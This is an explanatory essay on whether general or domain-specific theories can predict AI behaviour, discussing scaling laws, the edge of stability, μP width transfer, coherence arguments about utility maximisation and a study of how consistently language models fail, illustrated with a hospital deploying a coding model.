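# General and domain-specific theories of how AI systems behave

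## What a general theory of AI behaviour would have to do

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions to trillions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers until the program does well on examples. Because nobody writes the behaviour by hand, the people who build these systems have to study them afterwards, as biologists study organisms. Researchers disagree about what this study can produce. Some expect general theories that hold across many kinds of model, task and setting. Others favour domain-specific (or local) theories, each covering only a stated kind of model, behaviour, input or setting.

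The disagreement matters in practice when someone must judge how a system will behave in a setting where nobody has tested it. Suppose a company has tested a language model, a network trained to continue text, as a coding assistant. The model fixed bugs, followed instructions and asked before deleting files. A hospital now wants to use the same model to summarise patient notes and flag dangerous drug combinations, and must judge whether it will be as reliable there.

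Test scores on code are not enough to tell whether an AI system will also do well on patient notes. Any answer also depends on a theory of how such systems behave, usually an unstated one. Answering yes because the system did well on code assumes that whatever produced those results will also operate on patient notes. Saying that nobody can know until the hospital tries it assumes that good behaviour in one setting is no evidence about another, which is itself a sweeping claim about how these systems work. Even a trial on the ward helps only if later patients resemble the ones in the trial.

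In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) describes benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, as proxies for real use, and recalls a well-known failure in which image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. A test set full of pasture scenes would never have exposed the problem. Coding tests may similarly hide weaknesses that appear in other tasks, because a broken program often produces an error message that the model can react to, while a summary that leaves out an allergy produces none.

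### Open equations, unpredictable behaviour

Four ingredients fix a neural network, in the account of Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The architecture is a mathematical function, f(x; θ), that turns an input x into an output by a long chain of simple operations; θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, or parameters. The data are the training examples. The objective, L(θ), is a single number that measures how badly the network does on those examples. And the learning rule changes the parameters a little at a time, from a random starting point, so as to bring that number down:

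$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Gradient descent finds the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the error fastest (the gradient, ∇L), takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

None of this is secret in principle. A hospital that rents a model from a vendor may see little of it, but a researcher with full access can record every parameter and every intermediate value at every step, which is more than researchers in most sciences can observe. Simon and colleagues therefore argue that the main obstacle is complexity, not opacity. The ingredients interact, and small changes in settings such as the learning rate can alter the result in subtle ways. Nguyen gives a similar diagnosis. The functions are deeply nested, the objective has no simple bowl shape with one lowest point, and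 real data are too messy for the clean assumptions that proofs require.

A theory of AI behaviour, general or local, has to make statements about inputs that nobody has run, in terms that the person deciding can use. With the equations, anyone can run the network on an input and look at the output, but that measures only one case, and the hospital cares about notes that its staff have not written yet. The equations also don't describe behaviour in the hospital's terms. For a language model, L(θ) may measure the error in guessing the next word, but no term in it stands for "notices the drug interaction", so somebody has to supply the connection between the two.

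### What a theory rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper measured how much such a statement tells us by what it forbids. A theory's empirical content is the set of possible observations that would contradict it, so a theory that forbids more has more content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry traces the idea to a contrast he noticed early on between Einstein's theory of relativity and psychoanalysis. Relativity implied that massive bodies deflect light, which seemed highly improbable on the older physics and which Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have refuted. Psychoanalysis, as Popper saw it, could accommodate any human behaviour, and he counted this as its weakness.

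One could easily construct an equivalent theory for AI, in which a model does whatever its training has disposed it to do. This theory covers every model ever trained, but it fits equally well whether a model refuses a request or complies, so the hospital can't use it to predict which will happen.

A theory can gain empirical content by covering more cases or by making more precise predictions, so generality and empirical content are connected but different. Popper illustrated this with orbits. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" forbids more than "all planets move in circles" because it covers more bodies. It also forbids more than "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" because a circle is a special kind of ellipse, which makes the claim more precise. But "all planets move in circles" is narrower and more precise than "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses", and neither follows from the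 other, so this kind of comparison can't rank them. Much of the choice between local and general theories of AI is likewise between a narrow, precise theory and a broad, less precise one.

| Claim | How much it covers | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| "Larger models do better" | Any model, any task | Almost nothing, if a larger model that does worse can pass as an exception |
| A fitted scaling law, a formula relating a model's error to its size, data or computation | Models of one general design and training method, including larger ones that nobody has trained yet | Any final error well off the predicted curve |
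| "This model fails at this task under these conditions" | One model, one task, one set of conditions | Success by that model at that task under those conditions |

If the first claim allowed no exceptions, it would rule out a great deal, and a single disappointing large model would refute it. That is presumably why people say "tends to". The scaling law covers a huge range of model sizes, but it concerns an average error, and nobody can infer from an average error whether a model will misread a dosage. The third claim has very little content. All of it may be relevant to what the hospital needs, but if the ward's task differs slightly from the one in the claim, none of it may be relevant.

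In practice, a failed prediction rarely refutes a theory at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted this because the measurement may be wrong. For example, a training run that misses its predicted error may contain a bug. He was much more critical of theories whose defenders revise them after each failure until nothing can count against them, as he thought Marxists had done.

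Scope conditions are the stated conditions under which a theory claims to hold. They differ from excuses for a theory's failures mostly in being stated in advance. Simon and colleagues list seven requirements for the theory they hope to see, and one is that it be explicit about where it stops working. They expect it to break down for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. Because they conceded those cases in advance, they could not fairly excuse a failure on large, realistic networks by saying that those were also out of scope.

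A scope condition is useful only if somebody can check whether a new case satisfies it. For a learned system, the natural condition is "on inputs like the training data", but Nguyen points out that there is no generally reliable way to decide when an input is out of distribution, that is, drawn from a different source than the training data. The coding assistant's training data very probably included medical prose, but it is unclear whether this hospital's discharge letters, with their local abbreviations and half-finished tables, satisfy the condition. Until somebody can determine this, a theory that applies only "in distribution" rules out neither success nor failure on the ward.

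### Prediction without explanation, and the reverse

A theory can predict behaviour without explaining it, or explain it without predicting it. Scaling laws are an example of the first. Developers use them to forecast the final error of a large training run before paying for it, but the exponents, which determine how fast error falls as models grow, come from fitting curves to past runs. Simon and colleagues list deriving these exponents from first principles as an open problem, and say that no existing framework does so robustly across realistic settings.

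Biologists, by contrast, understand natural selection well but still find living systems hard to predict and control, as Nguyen observes. A doctor may know why bacteria evolve resistance to drugs without being able to predict which mutation will appear next, or when.

Prediction and explanation are useful in different ways to someone judging a system. With only a prediction, the hospital could plan around an expected error rate but couldn't tell which change, such as a new records system, might break the pattern. It would know what to watch if it had only an explanation, but not how often those things would go wrong. Explanations of networks are also easy to produce. Nguyen warns that several plausible accounts often fit the same behaviour, many of them thought up afterwards, so an explanation earns more trust if it also rules out something that nobody has yet looked for.

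By his standard, a general theory must apply far from the setting where it was worked out. Gravity on the Earth's surface also holds the Moon in its orbit, so the same law covers both. He says most known regularities of deep learning hold only in closely related settings, with scaling laws among the few exceptions.

### Four things "domain" can mean

A "domain-specific" theory might be specific in any of four ways, and arguments in this area often slide from one to another.

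A domain can be a family of models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, so a family is a set of instances that share some of these. A domain can also be a behaviour, such as refusing requests, doing arithmetic, or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. It can be a range of inputs, such as Python code, discharge letters, or photographs taken in daylight. Or it can be a deployment context, which includes the users, the inputs, the tools the system may use, the stakes and the surroundings.

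The last two are easy to confuse because new surroundings usually bring new inputs, but the surroundings can change while the input stays the same. For example, a model might receive the same discharge letter in a test, where nobody acts on its answer, and on a hospital ward, where a nurse does.

When the coding assistant moves to the hospital, the model stays the same but nearly everything else changes. A theory about that family of models would still apply, but we couldn't assume that a theory about the family's performance on code would. A theory can also be narrow in one respect and very general in others. For example, "chat models agree too readily with their users" concerns a single behaviour but covers many models, inputs and contexts. When somebody reports that a finding "generalises", it is therefore worth asking whether they mean across behaviours, models, inputs or contexts.

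### Laws for a population, or a portrait of one case

The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband drew a related distinction in 1894. In nomothetic inquiry, researchers look for laws and treat each particular thing as an example of a type. In idiographic inquiry, they try to describe one thing in its individuality, as a historian might describe one revolution. Windelband meant these as two goals of knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband* entry, so a researcher can study the same object either way. He added that idiographic work depends on general knowledge from nomothetic work.

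Trott applies the pair to language models. He thinks research into their internal mechanisms mostly aims at general claims. But researchers can only examine particular models, and they have no clear idea which population of models a sample should represent or what a representative sample would look like.

The hospital's interest is largely idiographic, since it wants to know about this model on these wards. That is different from wanting a local theory. "Models of this family lose track of doses when a table runs over two pages" would, if true, be a local theory, but it would still be a small law, with implications for tables that nobody has tried. A record of forty tables on which the model failed describes particular cases, and it implies nothing about other tables without a further assumption. Windelband's point about dependence applies here too, since even choosing which forty tables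 to try requires a hunch about what makes tables hard.

### Three levels of description

Researchers also differ over what kind of facts a theory should be about. Simon and colleagues distinguish three levels of studying a network, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. The physics covers the training process and its broad statistics, such as how error falls as parameters change. The biology covers the mechanisms, meaning the internal parts and interactions that produce a behaviour. The psychology covers capabilities, personality and goals. They note that these levels roughly resemble those of the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the physical implementation of a computation, the algorithm that carries it out, and what is being computed.

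In this scheme, a question about reliability on a ward is psychological. Simon and colleagues concede that their own subject, the physics, is farthest from that level, but they expect the study of mechanisms to connect the two. Nguyen is less sure that the levels can be separated cleanly. He argues that researchers in a mature science can usually assign a question to one scale, such as the cell or the atom, whereas in deep learning it is often unclear whether a behaviour stems from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. If the model drops an allergy from a summary, the cause could be any of these, or several at once.

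Choosing a level is separate from choosing between general and local theories. A scaling law is a fairly general claim at the level of physics, and an account of how one model adds two numbers is a local claim at the level of biology. Still, the three broad views that have formed tend to favour different levels.

One view holds that a general mathematical theory of how networks learn is achievable and has begun to appear. Simon and colleagues, who advocate this view, call the theory learning mechanics, though they also value "local theories" of small pieces of the subject along the way. A second view holds that a capable system's behaviour follows from its general aims or character, so someone who knew these could predict what it would do in situations where nobody had observed it. A third view holds that learned systems are too complex for general laws that rule out anything of interest,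 and that the usable theories are those of one kind of model, behaviour or setting.

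## The view that a general theory of learning is achievable

Simon and colleagues published their case for a general theory in April 2026. They call the theory learning mechanics because they think training resembles motion. The gradient moves a network through the space of its possible parameter settings, much as forces move an object through physical space. Physicists have good theories of motion, even for systems with far too many particles to follow individually, and Simon and colleagues want to borrow their methods.

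They want the theory to start from the definition of training, and any assumption it borrows along the way should eventually follow from that definition. It should make quantitative claims that simple experiments can check. It should cover the training process, the network's internal representations and its final parameters in a single account that is simple enough to give people insight. It should also let engineers choose training settings with far less trial and error, and give people working on AI safety firmer foundations.

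Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to describe coarse averages over many parameters and examples, such as a network's error on a whole test set, instead of every detail. It would predict what typically happens, without guaranteeing against the worst case. One of their examples of such a theory is the ideal gas law, which physicists derive by imagining infinitely many particles and which gives the pressure of a real gas without tracking any molecule. They admit that most averages over a network's parameters and examples seem to follow no simple law, so much of the work is finding the ones that do.

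### Five lines of evidence

Theorists can already solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. One example is the deep linear network, which has no nonlinear operations and only multiplies its input by one matrix after another. It can represent only linear relationships, but its training still shows much of what happens in ordinary networks. From suitable starting points, it learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, much as ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Another simplification treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their starting values. Theorists can predict the test error of these linearised networks accurately, but the networks learn no new internal features, so they often need more data than ordinary networks do.

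Simon and colleagues also point out that networks become easier to describe in the limit of infinite width or depth, and that simple empirical laws connect a few averages. They cite progress in understanding hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, and behaviour that very different networks share. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Separately trained networks may also represent their inputs in similar ways, though how similar depends on the measure.

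Exact solutions for toy networks won't persuade sceptics, who doubt that anything comparable holds for the networks people use. Results about realistic networks are better evidence, and some are precise enough that a simple calculation shows which outcomes they rule out.

### Predicting the error of a large language model

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

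$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. L, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data. Each tenfold increase in N or D shrinks the corresponding term by the same factor, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

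Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is over four times the size of the largest models in the fit and nearly three times as much text. The formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

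A model would have this loss if it gave the correct next token a probability of about one in seven every time.

Chinchilla took as much computation to train as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The same formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, which is higher than for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla should be the better model even though it is a quarter of the size. The rule that larger models do better would favor Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

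The coefficients turned out to be wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. They also found that rounding the published coefficients had made the fit worse. Without the rounding, the original prediction for Chinchilla would be 1.92. The original error bars were also so narrow that Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them.

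| Part of Chinchilla's predicted loss | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Cost of finite size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Cost of finite data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by only about 2 per cent, but the parts differ much more, so a formula can get the total nearly right while being wrong about where the loss comes from. On the original coefficients, a shortage of data accounts for over twice as much of the loss as on the corrected ones. The original coefficients imply that a training budget is best spent on roughly 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla after two other methods had pointed to it. The predicted totals also differ more at larger scales. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times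 its data, the original coefficients give 1.81 and the corrected ones 1.89. The first figure is slightly below the corrected floor, so no model could reach it if the correction is right, though the floor itself is uncertain by about 0.03.

Once its coefficients are fixed, the formula rules out many possible results. A final loss of 2.2 for Chinchilla would have contradicted either version. The formula fails when a network has very little data for its size. Five of the recovered runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of runs that used similar amounts of computation. Nobody has established why. The formula also becomes less accurate further from the range it was fitted to. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), its error was about three times as large far outside that range as inside it, and in another it was about four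 times as large. Far outside the range, a rival formula was much more accurate in the second comparison but hardly more accurate in the first.

The formula also needs new coefficients when the training data or the type of model changes. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted it to models trained on C4, a different collection of text, and found a floor of about 1.87. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied it to diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. The formula still fitted, and the best model size grew with computation at a similar rate, but the best training run for a given amount of computation used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's recipe.

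Even the training schedule can affect a scaling law. An earlier law, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), implied that someone with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could perform. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis in several ways and found that their advice still held.

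So the shape of the curve is fairly general, but the numbers needed to make a prediction from it depend on the kind of model, the training text and the training method. A theory that supplied those numbers would be a large advance. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, explains why predicting an exponent would be such a good test of a theory. The exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together, so a theory that predicted it correctly would probably explain how the three fit together.

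### The edge of stability

A second result concerns the path that training takes. Suppose the error is a valley, f(x) = ½ax², where a measures how sharply the valley curves and the bottom is at x = 0. The gradient at x is ax, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by (1 − ηa). With η = 0.01 and a = 150, this factor is −0.5, so each step crosses the valley and lands half as far from the bottom. With a = 250, it is −1.5, so each step lands 1.5 times as far away. The steps move away from the bottom when a is greater than 2/η, which is 200 here.

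A real network's error surface curves differently in different directions, and its sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that sharpness usually climbs during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then hovers at or just above that value. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it settles near 200. While sharpness hovers there, the error goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling in the long run. Much of the older theory had assumed that sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training.

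They also tested the idea by lowering the learning rate partway through training, which raised the boundary from 200 to 300. Sharpness started climbing again and stopped only at the new boundary. With momentum, a common variant in which each step carries over part of the previous one, the same reasoning gives a different boundary, and sharpness levelled off there.

For ordinary gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the result implies that sharpness cannot stay at 400, and that it cannot level off at 100 in the middle of training unless one of the known exceptions applies. If the learning rate is tiny, training may finish before sharpness reaches the boundary. Wide networks, shallow networks and easy tasks all produce less sharpening. With cross-entropy, a common measure of error, sharpness usually drops at the end of training.

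The most important restriction is that each step must use the gradient computed over the whole training set. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody trains networks that way because it is too slow. Engineers instead use a small random batch of examples for each step. Sharpness then doesn't settle at any particular value, although the learning rate and batch size still influence it.

These are good scope conditions because an engineer knows before training whether each step will use the whole training set, whereas the hospital has no reliable way of knowing whether its discharge letters resemble the training data. According to Simon and colleagues, later calculations explained part of the pattern by showing how the growing oscillations push a network towards flatter regions, which counteracts the climb in sharpness. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness climbs in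 the first place in realistic networks. Cohen and colleagues are also careful not to claim that sharpness is related to how well a network performs on new examples, so for now the result is about training rather than behaviour.

### Carrying a learning rate from small networks to large ones

The learning rate makes a large difference to how well training goes, and engineers usually find a good one by trying several. Doing this with a very large model takes too much computation. Under the standard setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, meaning that it has more units in each layer, so a rate chosen by testing a smaller, narrower model instead would be too high for the large one.

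Theorists solved this problem by studying networks as their width goes to infinity. Wider networks need smaller starting parameters to keep their internal signals from growing without bound, and how quickly the parameters shrink with width determines what kind of learning follows. If the final layer's starting parameters are scaled down by the square root of the width, the network learns through many tiny adjustments that add up to the right output while its internal features barely change, which theorists call lazy learning. If they are scaled down by the width itself, the network's parameters have to change much more during training, and it learns new features, which is called rich learning.

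Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows the difference in a small network, where 200 hidden units learn to imitate a network with only three. The units turned to line up with those three when the researchers scaled the output down, but hardly moved when the researchers scaled it up, even though the error still fell.

Any way of adjusting the settings with width produces one of these two kinds of learning, provided training neither stalls nor explodes. Most tasks require learning new features, so the theory leads to one recipe, the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. It sets the learning rate to η = η₀ · width^c, where the theory gives the exponent c and the engineer finds η₀ by trial on a small network. Yang and colleagues (2022) tested the recipe on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and the best η₀ stayed nearly constant as they widened the network.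 The theory would have been wrong if the best η₀ had kept drifting however wide the networks became.

The guarantee applies only when both networks are wide enough, and a theory of infinite width doesn't by itself determine how wide that is. Transfer works well at the widths people use, but theorists can only partly explain why. Depth needs a separate rule. The two candidate rules lead to different results in realistic transformers, and it isn't yet clear which matters more.

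Like scaling laws, these width calculations are on Nguyen's short list of theories that extrapolate far. They seem to me the best evidence for the general view, because here the theory came first.

Researchers found scaling laws and the edge of stability by measuring networks and looked for explanations afterwards, whereas they derived μP by calculation and then found that it worked.

This approach rests on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that a finite network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. On this view, making the network larger improves it mainly by reducing the approximation error. Nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely yet, but a general benefit of being finite that engineers could get in no other way would refute it.

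### Singular learning theory

Another group of researchers is pursuing the same goal with different mathematics. They start from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. They treat learning as Bayesian, with evidence shifting probability among possible parameter settings, and hope to explain training as a series of abrupt transitions that depend on the geometry of the error surface. Many of them previously studied the internal mechanisms of networks and now want to explain how those mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues regard them as allies in the search for a fundamental theory.

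### Objections and replies

People have tried to build a theory of neural networks for decades, so a sceptic may reasonably ask why they should succeed now. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that researchers have far more to measure than before, that many more people are working on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is a good answer to the claim that past failure proves a theory impossible, but it gives little reason to expect success, since a field can have plenty of data and people and still find no general laws.

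The record of earlier attempts is mixed. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested a theory that predicts a network's quality from the statistics of its parameters, without any test data. Across 19 image classifiers of one design, a measure based on the theory accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in test error, compared with 74 per cent for a standard measure of the size of the parameters. Across six classifiers of another design, the standard measure did better, with 98 per cent compared with 92. The theory often predicted quality well, but its advantage over the standard measure depended on the family of models.

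In *Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a reviewer says Simon and colleagues argue more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer complains that the field has mostly explained things people already knew, and that engineers who build language models report little benefit. The reviewer treats μP as the main exception, but argues that experiments or simple toy models could have led to the same recipe. This last point seems weak, and easier to answer than the complaint about breadth, because Simon and colleagues want a theory simple enough to give insight, so a short derivation of a useful result should count in their favour.

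A second, related objection is that the networks theorists understand are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues agree that working up to language models will take considerable time, but they count scaling laws and the rules for adjusting hyperparameters among the "local theories" that are already useful. This reply successfully defends the research, but it concedes that the theories available now are partial, each with its own conditions, and that nobody has yet derived them from common principles. Even so, a local theory can apply widely. μP concerns one aspect of training but applies to a great many networks, whereas a theory of how one model reads dosage tables would be narrow in nearly every respect.

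Others object that high-level behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of parameters and averages can't explain it. Simon and colleagues rely on research into mechanisms to connect the theory to behaviour, and admit that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to settle questions of meaning. For example, it is hard to write down a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats using the pixels of a photograph.

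Averaging makes this worse for the hospital. Suppose that one token in every million of a test text is a drug dose, and that a model's loss on doses is 10 higher than it should be, so it gives the correct dose about one twenty-thousandth of the proper probability. The average loss rises by only 0.00001. The two versions of the scaling law differ by 0.03 on Chinchilla, so no one could detect the failure from a predicted loss. The reply therefore depends on work on mechanisms that people still have to do. The LessWrong reviewer goes further and sees no hope that learning mechanics will ever reveal the algorithm inside a particular network or serve as a tool for auditing it.

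The last objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. The idea behind it is that if examples are labelled yes or no, and every possible labelling of the world is equally likely, a new example is a yes half the time whatever a learning method has already seen. Every method then does as well as tossing a coin. Learning works only because real data have structure that suits the learner, so a theory of networks alone can't explain why they succeed. In support of this, researchers have shown that networks can fit completely random labels, from which there is nothing to generalise.

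Simon and colleagues accept this and argue that science needs a theory of data as well as a theory of the learner. They point out that very different kinds of natural data share features. In most languages, a few words are very frequent and most are rare, in a regular proportion known as Zipf's law, and images and sounds show comparable regularities. Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?* (2023) summarises a similar, earlier argument by the theorist Misha Belkin that deep learning works because of "fundamental patterns in data", and that the universality of these patterns is a reason to expect general principles.

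In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, one reader took the theorem as a reason to look for the answer mainly in the data. The reviewer replied that the learner matters just as much, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. Both are right about what the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't rule out a general theory of learning on the kind of data people have.

It does, however, attach a condition to any such theory, and nobody can yet say exactly what the condition is. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* finds no existing theory of data satisfying. It considers the single-index model the nearest candidate, but that model assumes that only one direction in the input matters, and English text is far more complex than that. Zipf's law probably holds in discharge letters as it does elsewhere, but the hospital can't tell from that whether the letters share the structure that made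 the AI model reliable on code.

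## The view that behaviour follows from general aims or character

Learning mechanics starts from the training process, which is far removed from the behaviour a hospital would see, but other general theories start from the behaviour itself. People predict each other this way. Someone who knows that a colleague is honest and badly wants a promotion can guess how she'll act in a meeting about something new, without knowing how her brain works. If AI systems also have stable aims or a stable character, then the hospital could learn a good deal about how a model will behave on the ward from how it behaves as a coding assistant.

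### Any behaviour maximises something

One version of this idea comes from economics and decision theory. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. For each action, the agent averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the action with the highest average. According to the rational-agent account, any sufficiently capable AI system will act as if it were doing this, however its developers built it.

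Coherence arguments support this view. A person might pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. She then has her tea back and is three pence poorer. Every agent that departs from expected utility has a similar problem, because some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. A system much cleverer than people would presumably notice such losses before we did, so to us it should look like an expected utility maximiser.

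In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed how little follows from this. Take any policy, meaning a rule that gives the system's action after every possible history of events. Then define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

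The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the system maximises this function. Suppose that after reading a note, the hospital's model can only flag a dangerous drug combination or stay silent.

| What the model does | A utility function that this maximises |
|---|---|
| Always flags | 1 for flagging, 0 for silence |
| Never flags | 0 for flagging, 1 for silence |
| Flags on odd-numbered notes only | 1 for flagging an odd-numbered note or staying silent on an even-numbered one, 0 otherwise |

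All three models are flawless utility maximisers, including the one that ignores half the patients. Learning that a model maximises expected utility therefore tells the hospital nothing about the next note, and the bare theory has no empirical content. (The construction needs a small repair if an action can end the process early, because the system might then gain by taking a "wrong" action now and collecting more points later. Giving it zero from its first departure onwards fixes this.)

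John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which underlies many coherence arguments, has mathematical content, but most of its conditions concern choices between gambles. Shah considers an observer who sees only what the system does in a world without chance. The only remaining condition is that preferences must not be circular, and the observer can always satisfy it by ranking the history that actually happened above all others. For example, the woman with the tea is coherent if she enjoys swapping drinks.

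### Restricting what a system can want

The theory again rules out some behaviour if its defenders limit the permitted utility functions. Suppose that the model cares only about what happens to patients, and not about the numbers on their notes. Suppose also that a doctor checks a prescription whenever the model flags it and never otherwise, and that the model isn't indifferent between a check and no check. The third model in the table is now impossible, since a system that prefers a check for one patient must prefer it for an identical patient on the next note. One observation therefore has implications for many cases. The first two models are both still possible, and to choose between them somebody has to find out what the system wants.

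The restricted theory is less general because it no longer covers a system whose aims concern how it acts, such as one that refuses to lie whatever the consequences, or a system that has no aims and acts at random. Anyone who applies the theory to a particular model needs a reason to think that the model's aims concern outcomes.

There may well be reasons besides intelligence to expect AI systems to have goals. Shah objects only to inferring goals from intelligence alone, and he treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate argument. Training could also favour goal-directed systems, because a method that rewards only results will tend to weed out systems that waste effort returning to where they started. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than the original one, that coherence arguments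 imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. I find the idea of such a pressure plausible, but it doesn't specify how quickly systems will become goal-directed, so a system that currently shows no consistent goals doesn't contradict it.

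A system's aims are also hard to infer from its behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider agents whose degree of rationality the observer doesn't know. Even an observer who knew such an agent's complete policy couldn't determine its preferences from that alone. A model that doesn't warn about a dangerous drug combination may lack the aim of protecting the patient, or it may have that aim but be bad at pharmacology. To infer the model's goal, the hospital must first assume something about how competently the model pursues it.

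### Do a model's errors serve one aim?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models are when they fail. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a muddled one should fail differently each time. They gave each question to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

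Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The main quantity, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where all errors are consistent, to 1, where none are.

For example, suppose two coding models each fail 10 per cent of a set of software tests. The first always fails the same tests, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a one in ten chance of failing any test on any attempt. Its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Someone who knew which tests the first model fails could predict its next failure, but they could predict little about the second model's failures beyond their rate.

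Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so the researchers also divided attempts at the same question at the median length and compared the two groups. The random share of error was substantially larger in the longer attempts, even though their accuracy was similar.

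The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

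Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. The results on size tested this earlier prediction and supported it only in part. RobertM, a LessWrong critic, points out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that in another family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

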